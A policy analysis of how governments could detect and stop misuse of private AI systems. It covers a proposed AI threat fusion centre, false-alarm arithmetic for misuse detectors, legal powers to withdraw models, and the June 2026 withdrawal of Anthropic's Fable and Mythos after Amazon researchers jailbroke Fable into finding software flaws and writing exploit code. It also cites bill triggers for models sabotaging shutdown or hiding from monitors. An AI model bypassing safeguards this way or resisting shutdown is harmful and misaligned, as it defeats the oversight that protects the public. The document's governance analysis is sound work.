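The US government created the standing Nuclear Emergency Support Team soon after an embarrassing response to a hoax in 1974. An extortionist claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston and demanded $200,000. Government scientists set out to search the city with radiation detectors but, by the usual account, forgot the tools they needed to install the detectors in rented vans.

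Many members of the US Nuclear Emergency Support Team have other jobs at weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. When a threat comes in, they judge whether it is technically credible, use vans and aircraft to search for radioactive material, and advise bomb technicians on how to disable a device. They have no authority to arrest anyone or take over the investigation, which the FBI leads inside the United States.

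By one often-repeated count, the team heard of about 125 threats in its first few decades and sent people out for about 30, all of which were false alarms. A full-time team might lose its skills with so few deployments, whereas scientists who go back to their laboratories stay expert between calls. The same arrangement would suit AI, because a specialist who spent two years waiting for an emergency would know mostly about old models.

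The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that runs the team, already tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. A company can't easily do this alone. Much of the information that would make an answer dangerous is secret, so the company's engineers may not know whether a bomb design from the model would work.

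### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes a permanent body, the AI Threat Fusion Center, that would give AI companies and the government this kind of access to each other's secrets. Hersman, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. The center would model its legal oversight and its handling of Americans' data on those of the National Counterterrorism Center.

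The proposal responds to a dispute over Anthropic's model Mythos. On June 12, 2026, the government forced the company to withdraw Mythos and its more heavily guarded version, Fable. Anthropic said a narrow jailbreak had prompted the forced withdrawal, and it restored both models on June 30 after reaching an agreement with officials. Hersman calls this a "pickup game", in which the two sides had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went.

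Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile weapons programme is stuck on one step in growing a pathogen. An AI developer that knew this could adjust its filters to look for questions about that step. If the developer had already seen several accounts asking about it, the agency would badly want to know. Today neither side has a routine, classified way of telling the other. Hersman's centre would carry such information in both directions. It would also run classified tests of frontier models, advise on whether sensitive scientific data is safe to publish, and pass on warnings in a crisis.

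Companies would hand over patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreign groups were targeting or misusing them. They would keep identifiable user logs and trade secrets to themselves. The centre would stay separate from both foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement, with firewalls to stop officials from using companies' information to punish them.

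The centre would deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, starting with biological ones. Hersman argues that cyberattacks are common and that organisations already exist to share information about them, whereas governments and companies have no established channel for biological threats. This division of work is sensible, even though the evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons is weaker than the evidence that it helps them carry out cyberattacks. If AI does help someone make a biological weapon, governments will have few past cases to learn from.

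Secrecy limits how much good the centre could do. American clearances are slow and go almost entirely to citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners. Hersman therefore proposes a small core of cleared experts, one-off briefings for others, and "tear lines", which mark the part of a secret report that readers with lower or no clearance may see. Even so, a cleared employee might learn which experiment worries the government but be unable to tell the engineers who build the filter. The centre's usefulness would depend largely on how quickly officials produced versions of the reports that those engineers could read.

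Existing law can also discourage companies from sharing information. Export controls can make it illegal to pass on findings that would help someone build a weapon, so companies may find it safest to keep quiet about them. Antitrust lawyers may worry when rivals pool information. Hersman thinks a formal centre could reduce both problems by specifying who may receive what, and by combining anonymised data inside the centre instead of letting companies exchange it directly. She concedes that Congress may need to act on the export rules.

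A new centre might duplicate existing ones. The law already provides for a National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which coordinates intelligence on foreign biological threats and passes it to health departments, although the president may waive the requirement to have one. Its listed duties do not mention AI companies. CSET suggests lighter arrangements, such as having the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, act as the companies' point of contact with security agencies. These would be quicker to set up but would not supply secure buildings, classified computers or cleared staff, which are Hersman's main reasons for wanting a centre.

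The centre's separation from law enforcement should make companies more willing to talk, but it limits what the centre can do in an emergency. If a developer finds a user who seems to be preparing an attack, the centre can study the pattern but cannot learn the user's name or make an arrest. The developer still needs a direct way to reach an FBI task force, which both sides should agree on beforehand. The centre would be even less able to counter misuse by a company's own leaders, since it would depend on the company for information and companies would help govern it.

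### What went wrong at the fusion centres

Hersman's name for the centre recalls the "fusion centers" that American states and cities set up after 9/11, offices where local police and federal officials combine information about possible threats. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supported them with money and staff. In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year investigation of these offices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), it concluded that the system threatened civil liberties and did little against terrorism.

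The investigators read 13 months of reports that DHS staff at the centres had drafted in 2009 and 2010. Reviewers in Washington cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect Americans' privacy. Only 94 of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS published had any connection to terrorism. The subcommittee called the intelligence "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely". It found no case in which the reporting had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot. DHS could not say exactly how much it had spent on the centres, and estimated between $289 million and $1.4 billion.

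One case it examined was a supposed cyberattack. In November 2011 the Illinois fusion centre reported that a hacker using a Russian address had broken into a water utility's control system and burned out a pump. The FBI investigated and found that the login belonged to a contractor who had connected at the utility's request months earlier, while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had failed on its own. Nobody at the fusion centre had phoned the contractor before it issued the warning.

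Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (2012) collects replies from the centres' many defenders. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, said that the centres had produced hundreds of tips and leads for FBI investigations. He also complained that the investigators had looked at raw reports and ignored the finished intelligence that analysts in Washington made from them. DHS said that the data were two or three years old and that it had already fixed many of the problems. Police associations said that the centres also helped to solve ordinary crimes, and that the investigators had misunderstood the centres, which states and cities run.

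Lieberman has a point, since a poor report can still contain the one detail someone else needs. But the claim about ordinary crime is a partial concession, because Congress paid for these offices to prevent terrorism. Local terrorist plots were too rare to keep more than 70 offices busy, so their staff reported on other things.

Neither side could settle the matter, because DHS had no good measure of what the centres achieved. Congress's auditors at GAO had asked in 2010 for standard measures of the centres' results and value, and DHS had agreed to develop them. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senator Collins’ Statement on Fusion Centers Report*, Senator Susan Collins called the Senate study an important contribution and asked for better measures, clearer budgets and proper training for analysts. By the following summer DHS was running a yearly assessment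 of all 78 centres. The Department of Homeland Security's *2013 Fusion Center Assessment* presents this as part of a wider programme to demonstrate the centres' value.

Information did not always flow from DHS to the fusion centres either. House committee staff later found that fewer than one in four centres received reports from the DHS branch responsible for cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *House committee dings DHS’s cyber intelligence for fusion centers*. Hersman is therefore right to insist on two-way sharing, but calling it "bidirectional" in a founding document won't make it happen.

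Her centre would have better odds in some respects, because it would be one office instead of dozens, it would be staffed by specialists, and the companies could complain if they got nothing back. But it would still be looking for something very rare. The number of reports it received would be a poor measure of its usefulness, so it should record from the start how often a report led to a changed filter, the closure of a dangerous account or an investigation.

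### One true alarm in twelve thousand

Even an excellent detector produces false alarms when threats are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1.2 billion people use AI models and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. A detector examines each user once, catching 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else.

The detector finds 99 of the 100 planners. It also flags 0.1 percent of 1.2 billion innocent people, or 1.2 million, so only about one flag in 12,000 is correct. If human reviewers spent ten minutes on each flag, they would need 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people.

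A flag is still useful evidence, because the detector is 990 times as likely to flag a planner as an innocent user (99 percent divided by 0.1 percent). A flag therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 990, but those odds started at one in 12 million, so guilt remains unlikely. A second check of the same quality would multiply the odds by 990 again if its errors were independent of the first detector's.

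| Stage | Planners left | Innocent users left | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| One check | 99 | 1.2 million | 1 in 12,000 |
| Second check, fully independent | 98 | 1,200 | 1 in 13 |
| Second check that repeats a tenth of the first check's false alarms | 98 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,200 |

One in 13 is good enough to justify a closer look by trained investigators, but one in 1,200 is not much use to them. The last row of the table is probably more realistic.

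A filter may flag a virologist who asks a model how a virus escapes the immune system, because the question resembles one that an attacker might ask. A second model that reads the same conversation may well make the same mistake, because it is judging the same suspicious words. A human reviewer has the same text and also knows that a machine has flagged it. An attacker with a convincing story about working for a security firm may likewise fool both models.

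Real detectors also face harder conditions than this one. They usually check individual messages, and people send many of them. If each message independently had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, about 63 percent of innocent users who sent 1,000 messages a year would trigger at least one. Companies also don't know their error rates this precisely. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a filter it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration caught about 95 percent of the dangerous prompts in a test of a few hundred artificial prompts, and flagged none of the harmless ones. A test that small can't distinguish a filter with no false alarms from one with a rate of 0.1 percent, which would produce 1.2 million false alarms across 1.2 billion people.

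A better second check would use evidence from a different source, such as an order for unusual DNA, a purchase of laboratory equipment, or an intelligence report that links the user to a hostile group. The virologist's innocent question does not make her more likely to appear in a report about a foreign weapons programme. This is probably the best argument for combining companies' information with the state's, as Hersman wants.

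But her privacy rule makes it difficult, because without names or other identifying details, nobody at the centre can check whether a flagged account belongs to someone in an intelligence file. Giving the centre the names of all 1.2 million flagged users would be appalling. It would be more reasonable to let investigators ask a court for a name, but only after the company's own checks had cut the list down, and only when the remaining evidence was serious.

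The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a model wrongly refuses to answer a virologist's question, she loses some time, but a visit from an FBI task force could damage her career. A company can therefore use a sensitive filter to decide which answers to withhold, while a response team needs much more evidence before it treats someone as a suspect.

### Uranium, suspects and ordinary questions

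Nuclear searchers have false alarms too. Cat litter, ceramic tiles and patients who have recently had certain medical scans can all set off radiation detectors. But an officer can then use a different instrument to identify the radioactive substance and tell the potassium in cat litter from uranium. AI investigators have no second measurement like this, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may differ only in what they intend to do with the AI's answer.

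A nuclear bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few facilities can produce and governments guard closely. Shielding can hide uranium from a detector a few metres away, but searchers at least have an object to look for and a limited number of places it could have come from. By contrast, anyone can open an account with an AI company, and an open-weight model leaves no trace that a detector van could pick up from the street. For biological attacks, searching for physical evidence makes more sense at the laboratory stage, when the attacker has to obtain materials and equipment.

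Counterterrorism analysts can often start with people they already know about. They know the names of hostile groups, some of the members, and how the groups communicate and move money, so a new phone number matters if it has called a known suspect. This approach should also work against foreign intelligence services and established criminal gangs that misuse AI.

It works much less well against a stranger with no record, and it can fail even when the suspect is writing to a known extremist. In late 2008 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, began sending messages to Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical preacher in Yemen. A task force in San Diego noticed the messages and alerted its counterpart in Washington, where an investigator decided they fitted Hasan's research on Islam and military service. In November 2009 Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas.

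The problem is worse in biology, because the people best able to misuse dangerous information often have the best reasons to ask for it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later said the scientific evidence alone did not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a government expert with a security clearance whose work gave him a reason to handle anthrax. An AI threat centre would employ people with similar knowledge, so it would need to watch for misuse by its own staff.

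The law also makes nuclear cases simpler than AI cases. A private person who has a nuclear bomb is committing a crime whatever he plans to do with it, so the FBI can seize it without first proving his intentions. Having an AI account is legal, and so is asking most questions about viruses or computer security. Investigators therefore have to show what a particular user meant to do, often from a conversation that an honest researcher could have had.

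## The legal power to restrict or shut down a private AI system

Having an AI account is legal, so officials need legal authority to stop someone from using a model. Four powers are useful, and a government may have one without the others: obtaining information, such as the account records in the hospital attack; restricting who may use a model; ordering the developer to withdraw the model from everyone; and acting directly on computers, without waiting for a company to obey. American law gives officials broad power to obtain information, some power to keep foreigners from using a model, and very little power to take a model off the market.

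### Obtaining information

Criminal investigators are well equipped to obtain records from online services. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a judge can issue a warrant requiring an online service to hand over a customer's messages if investigators show good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena is enough for the customer's name, payment details and connection records. Investigators can also tell the company to keep its records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant. If the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, it may hand records over immediately.

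Congress wrote this law for email and file storage, but it would probably produce the hospital attacker's records within a day or so. It's much less useful when a new model has a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet, because a judge can't issue a warrant without a suspected crime.

President Biden tried to fill this gap with a reporting requirement in his 2023 executive order. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping industry ready to supply the military, which lets the president demand reports from companies and inspect their premises where necessary to carry out the Act. Using it to demand AI test results stretched the Act's purpose, which is mainly to secure what industry can supply for national defence, not to assess whether a model could help criminals. No court had ruled on this use of the Act when President Trump revoked the order. A developer that declined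 CAISI's voluntary agreements would now be breaking no law.

### Restricting who may use a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive products or know-how abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule doesn't cover releases to lawful permanent residents.

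BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company overnight, without public consultation, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule.

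Chips are easy to fit into this system because the seller hands something over. With a hosted model, it isn't obvious what the export is. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three answers:

- The export could be the model's weights. They are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they never leave the developer's servers. A control on them would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees, perhaps including the people needed to fix a dangerous flaw.
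- It could be particular answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify.
- It could be any use of the running model. This would cover every foreign customer, but it has the weakest legal support.

BIS has long taken the opposite view on remote use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on the BIS website. Under these opinions, using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS the power to control remote use, which suggests that most members thought it didn't already have that power.

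The government could reply that distillation lets a customer copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* challenges this argument by comparing models with ordinary software. With enough work, a skilled programmer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet BIS's deemed export rule covers only the source code. If that kind of extraction doesn't turn a program into controlled technology, it's hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

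The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most American sanctions. Once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, he can block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The Act would work well against a named foreign hacking group. But it doesn't let the president block "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and it doesn't help against an American criminal attacking American hospitals.

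The US government's power to make an unwilling developer close an account depends largely on who holds it. If the holder is a foreigner, officials can put him on a sanctions list or send the developer an "is informed" letter that names him. If he is an American, no agency has a general power to cut him off. Prosecutors can ask a court to stop an ongoing fraud, or rely on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In 2016 the FBI used the act to get an order that Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the order, a judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in another case, and the FBI dropped the matter after it found another way into the phone.

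Most developers would close the account anyway, because a company that knowingly keeps serving a user who is attacking hospitals risks prosecution for helping. The gap matters most when the company's own managers are misusing the model.

### Ordering a model withdrawn

No American statute clearly authorises an official to take an AI model off the market. The laws that come closest are for other things.

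The Defense Production Act is designed to make companies produce. It lets the president require a company to fill government orders before others, as President Trump did in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. The president can also allocate materials and services, and might try to allocate a developer's servers to some other use. But the Act allows interference with civilian markets mainly for scarce goods needed for defence, and a dangerous model that anyone can use for a few dollars would be hard to classify as scarce.

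The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. But the deletion order followed an investigation and a settlement, and to use this power again the Commission would have to show that a developer had misled or unfairly harmed consumers.

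A provision of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. A lawyer might argue that a data centre is such a facility, though this would be a stretch. Without a statute to rely on, the president has a weak legal case for shutting down a private system. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

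### Acting directly on computers

The FBI can use a search warrant to remove malicious code from hacked machines. It can also seize computers used in a crime, but this is a poor way to stop a model. The developer may run the model in several data centres alongside other work, so seizing one set of servers would interrupt innocent customers while requests to the model moved to other servers.

The government may also have to pay damages if it seizes the wrong machines. In 1990 the Secret Service raided Steve Jackson Games, a small Texas publisher, and took a computer that held its customers' private email. The company had done nothing wrong, and a court awarded it damages. A warrant can let agents into a building, but to shut down a frontier model without the developer's engineers, they would also need to know which machines ran it and how to stop them from restarting.

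### The European Commission and Britain

European law is much clearer about withdrawal. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind most chatbots. It can demand documents and test a model itself, through the developer's normal interface or with deeper access, including to source code. If necessary, it can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

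The Commission normally gives the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but it can skip this step in an urgent case. It may also start with a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer binding commitments. This process is far more orderly than sending the developer an unexplained letter, but it is probably slower.

These powers apply to developers and their models. The Commission can't use them to close a criminal's account, arrest him or recall an open-weight model. National security remains the responsibility of the member states.

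Britain has no comparable law for AI models, so in a crisis the government would probably turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, ministers can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including taking property. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the measures must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even if they do, though ministers can then make new ones.

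This power is very broad, but ministers did not use it even for the Covid-19 pandemic, when they preferred other legislation. It also applies only within Britain, so ministers could order companies there to block a model but could not use it to shut down servers abroad, where most frontier models run. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 separately lets the intelligence agencies hack equipment under a warrant that a minister issues and a judicial commissioner approves. In an emergency, Britain could therefore probably cut off much domestic use of a model, but shutting it down completely would require the cooperation of companies in California.

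Under rules from 2023, China's regulators can order a provider to suspend a public generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct violations or the case is serious.

### Shutdown bills in Congress

The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require large developers to keep the ability to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut the model down completely. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order, through CISA, whichever of these steps fits the danger. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, and let officials check that it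 had obeyed.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the penalty for defying an emergency order at up to $20 million a day. The bill applies to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if their operator earned at least $500 million from them the year before. Read strictly, the revenue requirement might exclude a newly released model, when nobody knows much about how people will misuse it, unless officials count a whole family of models as one technology.

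The bill has a bigger gap in its coverage of misuse. Its triggers include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. A jailbroken model that follows a criminal's instructions to lock up hospital records may not meet any of these triggers. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test.

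On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unpassed bills expire. He will then join the leadership of a Democratic House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities improve the prospects of a new version but are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

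The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill from the same week, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These duties would give the government more information but no power to shut a system down. In September one of the bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte, was hoping for a committee hearing in November. The Remote Access Security Act would fill a gap in the legal basis for denying foreigners access to hosted models, but it had not become law by the end of June.

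### From a phone call to a shutdown

By then the Commerce Department had acted as if it already had that power. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending computer networks. By the end of that Friday, no customer could use either version.

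Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the most detailed chronology, but relies heavily on unnamed people from both sides. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, gives the most reliable time.

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials that it has got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also call by Friday morning | Unnamed sources, to Axios |
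| Friday, June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and fail | An unnamed official, to Axios |
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" | An unnamed Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 5:21 pm | The government's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10:00 pm | Users lose access to Fable | Axios |

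The process took the government about a day from Amazon's call and less than five hours from the letter. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The official describes a morning of patient persuasion, while the Anthropic source describes an ultimatum with no details.

The accounts also differ on what the government had agreed to beforehand. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had known the release date and had not objected. Demir (2026), relaying another Axios report for Anadolu Agency, cites a source who said the government had approved Fable's release. In its statement, Anthropic claims only that American officials had helped test the safeguards in the preceding weeks.

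Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Bloomberg's report as carried by News Times, says that Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

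The restriction covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. He never ordered a shutdown, and on paper Americans could go on using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An ordinary login doesn't reveal it, and many requests don't come from a person logging in. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that companies had built the models into sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents. If an American firm's software sent Fable a request on behalf of an employee in Toronto, Anthropic would see only the American firm. Anthropic therefore turned off both models for everyone.

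### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) confirms that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. Their prompts had led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement did not mention that code and described only a few minor, previously known flaws.

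Anthropic argues that none of this required Fable. It says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

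The most detailed public case for the government comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and that it imposed export controls as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

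These accounts partly address different questions. The Washington consultant Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests for whether to control a model. The first, which Anthropic uses, is whether the model adds anything to what an attacker could already do by other means. The second is whether it has a dangerous ability at all, whatever else is available. The second test has some merit, since waiting for proof that an ability is new may mean acting too late, but nearly every frontier model would fail it. The administration seems to have used a standard between the two, since an official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

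Anthropic's later proposal for rating jailbreaks shows why reasonable people might disagree about this one. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique added almost nothing and was narrow, but it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which anyone could think of and try. It might therefore score low on the first two measures and high on the other two.

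Officials may also have acted because they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer mentions a report of this fear, but the report has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company.

### A letter built for chip exporters

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a BIS rule for items that foreign military intelligence services might obtain, which applies to certain countries, including China and Russia.

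The military-intelligence ground would suit an order to keep Mythos from a Chinese spy agency, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner, including people with no link to military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. He did not say what a military intelligence service would do with the models. Both grounds also depend on the doubtful idea that answering someone's prompt is an export.

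The interim-control ground has its own procedure. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they said the law required. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

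Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered part of this at a hearing the following month (S&P Global, 2026). He said other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to for an "is informed" letter. He also said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI also did the evaluation behind the order, it would be useful to know what it found.

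Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to cancel the order. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export. The next Commerce secretary can therefore issue a similar order while that question remains unsettled.

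The government's history with Anthropic makes it harder to take the order at face value. In February and March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record for those actions as "slim". Hegseth also publicly celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted from spite, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had little reason to invent a problem, but the government chose a method that left the public no way to check.

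### Trusted partners first

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic, the approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter changed nothing for Fable 5.

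On June 30 he dropped the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic had in the meantime trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. In addition, the company promised to:

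- give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards;
- report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a vaguer line from the June 26 letter, in which Lutnick records a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Neither side has explained what the government may do if it dislikes a future release.

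Foreign defenders waited longest to regain access. Axios reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered when the models were withdrawn, but it names no country or organisation, so the damage is hard to judge. Anthropic said on June 30 that it had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about Glasswing's other partners, at home and abroad. By then Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to anyone, so the government evidently kept some say over foreign access after lifting the legal order that had created it.

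On June 26 another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, said that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had not been ordered to. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to use if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government. Although a voluntary process would not normally require approval, Lutnick wrote when Fable became available again that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to the Miami Herald.

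### How much the June order proves

The June order is good evidence that a state can get a frontier model withdrawn within hours, without a new law or a standing response team. The order worked because one company controlled every copy and obeyed a letter that it thought was wrong. Anthropic's staff turned the models off, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a chief executive defied the order or was the one misusing the models. The order also did not affect Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that Anthropic says could do everything in Amazon's report.

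It is still unknown whether officials had good grounds. The public technical evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to. Officials may have had secret intelligence they could not publish. The dispute ended with a new filter for one jailbreak, which is weak evidence against that, because the filter would do little about a Chinese group that already had access to Mythos. Either the jailbreak was the main worry, or officials settled for less than they needed.

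The case that the tool was badly chosen is stronger. Nationality has little to do with misuse. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left American criminals with full access to Fable while cutting off a hospital in Canada. Lutnick could also have exempted trusted defenders and Anthropic's foreign engineers on June 12, since he used the same power to do so two weeks later. In his defence, an official who thinks a cyberweapon is loose has little time to draft an order carefully, and withdrawing a system by mistake is easier to undo than a successful attack.

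That defence is stronger for Fable than for Mythos. Amazon had reported a way to get around Fable's safeguards and reach some of the abilities underneath. Glasswing's partners did not need a jailbreak, because Anthropic had already given them access to those abilities through Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Unless the report about the Chinese group was true, taking Mythos away from the partners protected nobody and left them less able to find flaws that an attacker might use.

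## The bodies and staff that governments have today

The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, although neither of the two directives on AI security that President Trump had issued earlier that month mentioned them. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, lists eleven departments, agencies and groups of agencies that share the work. Several have something that a response team would need, but none is responsible for all of detecting, investigating and stopping the misuse of private AI systems.

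| Body | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Foreign intelligence, many cyber specialists, classified computers | Power to arrest anyone or give AI companies orders |
| CAISI | Testing agreements with developers, some knowledge of both cyber and biological risks | Investigators, legal powers, enough staff |
| CISA | Contacts with hospitals, power companies and the like | Power over AI companies, about a third of its former staff |
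| FBI | Warrants, arrests, experience with hackers | A routine supply of information from AI companies |
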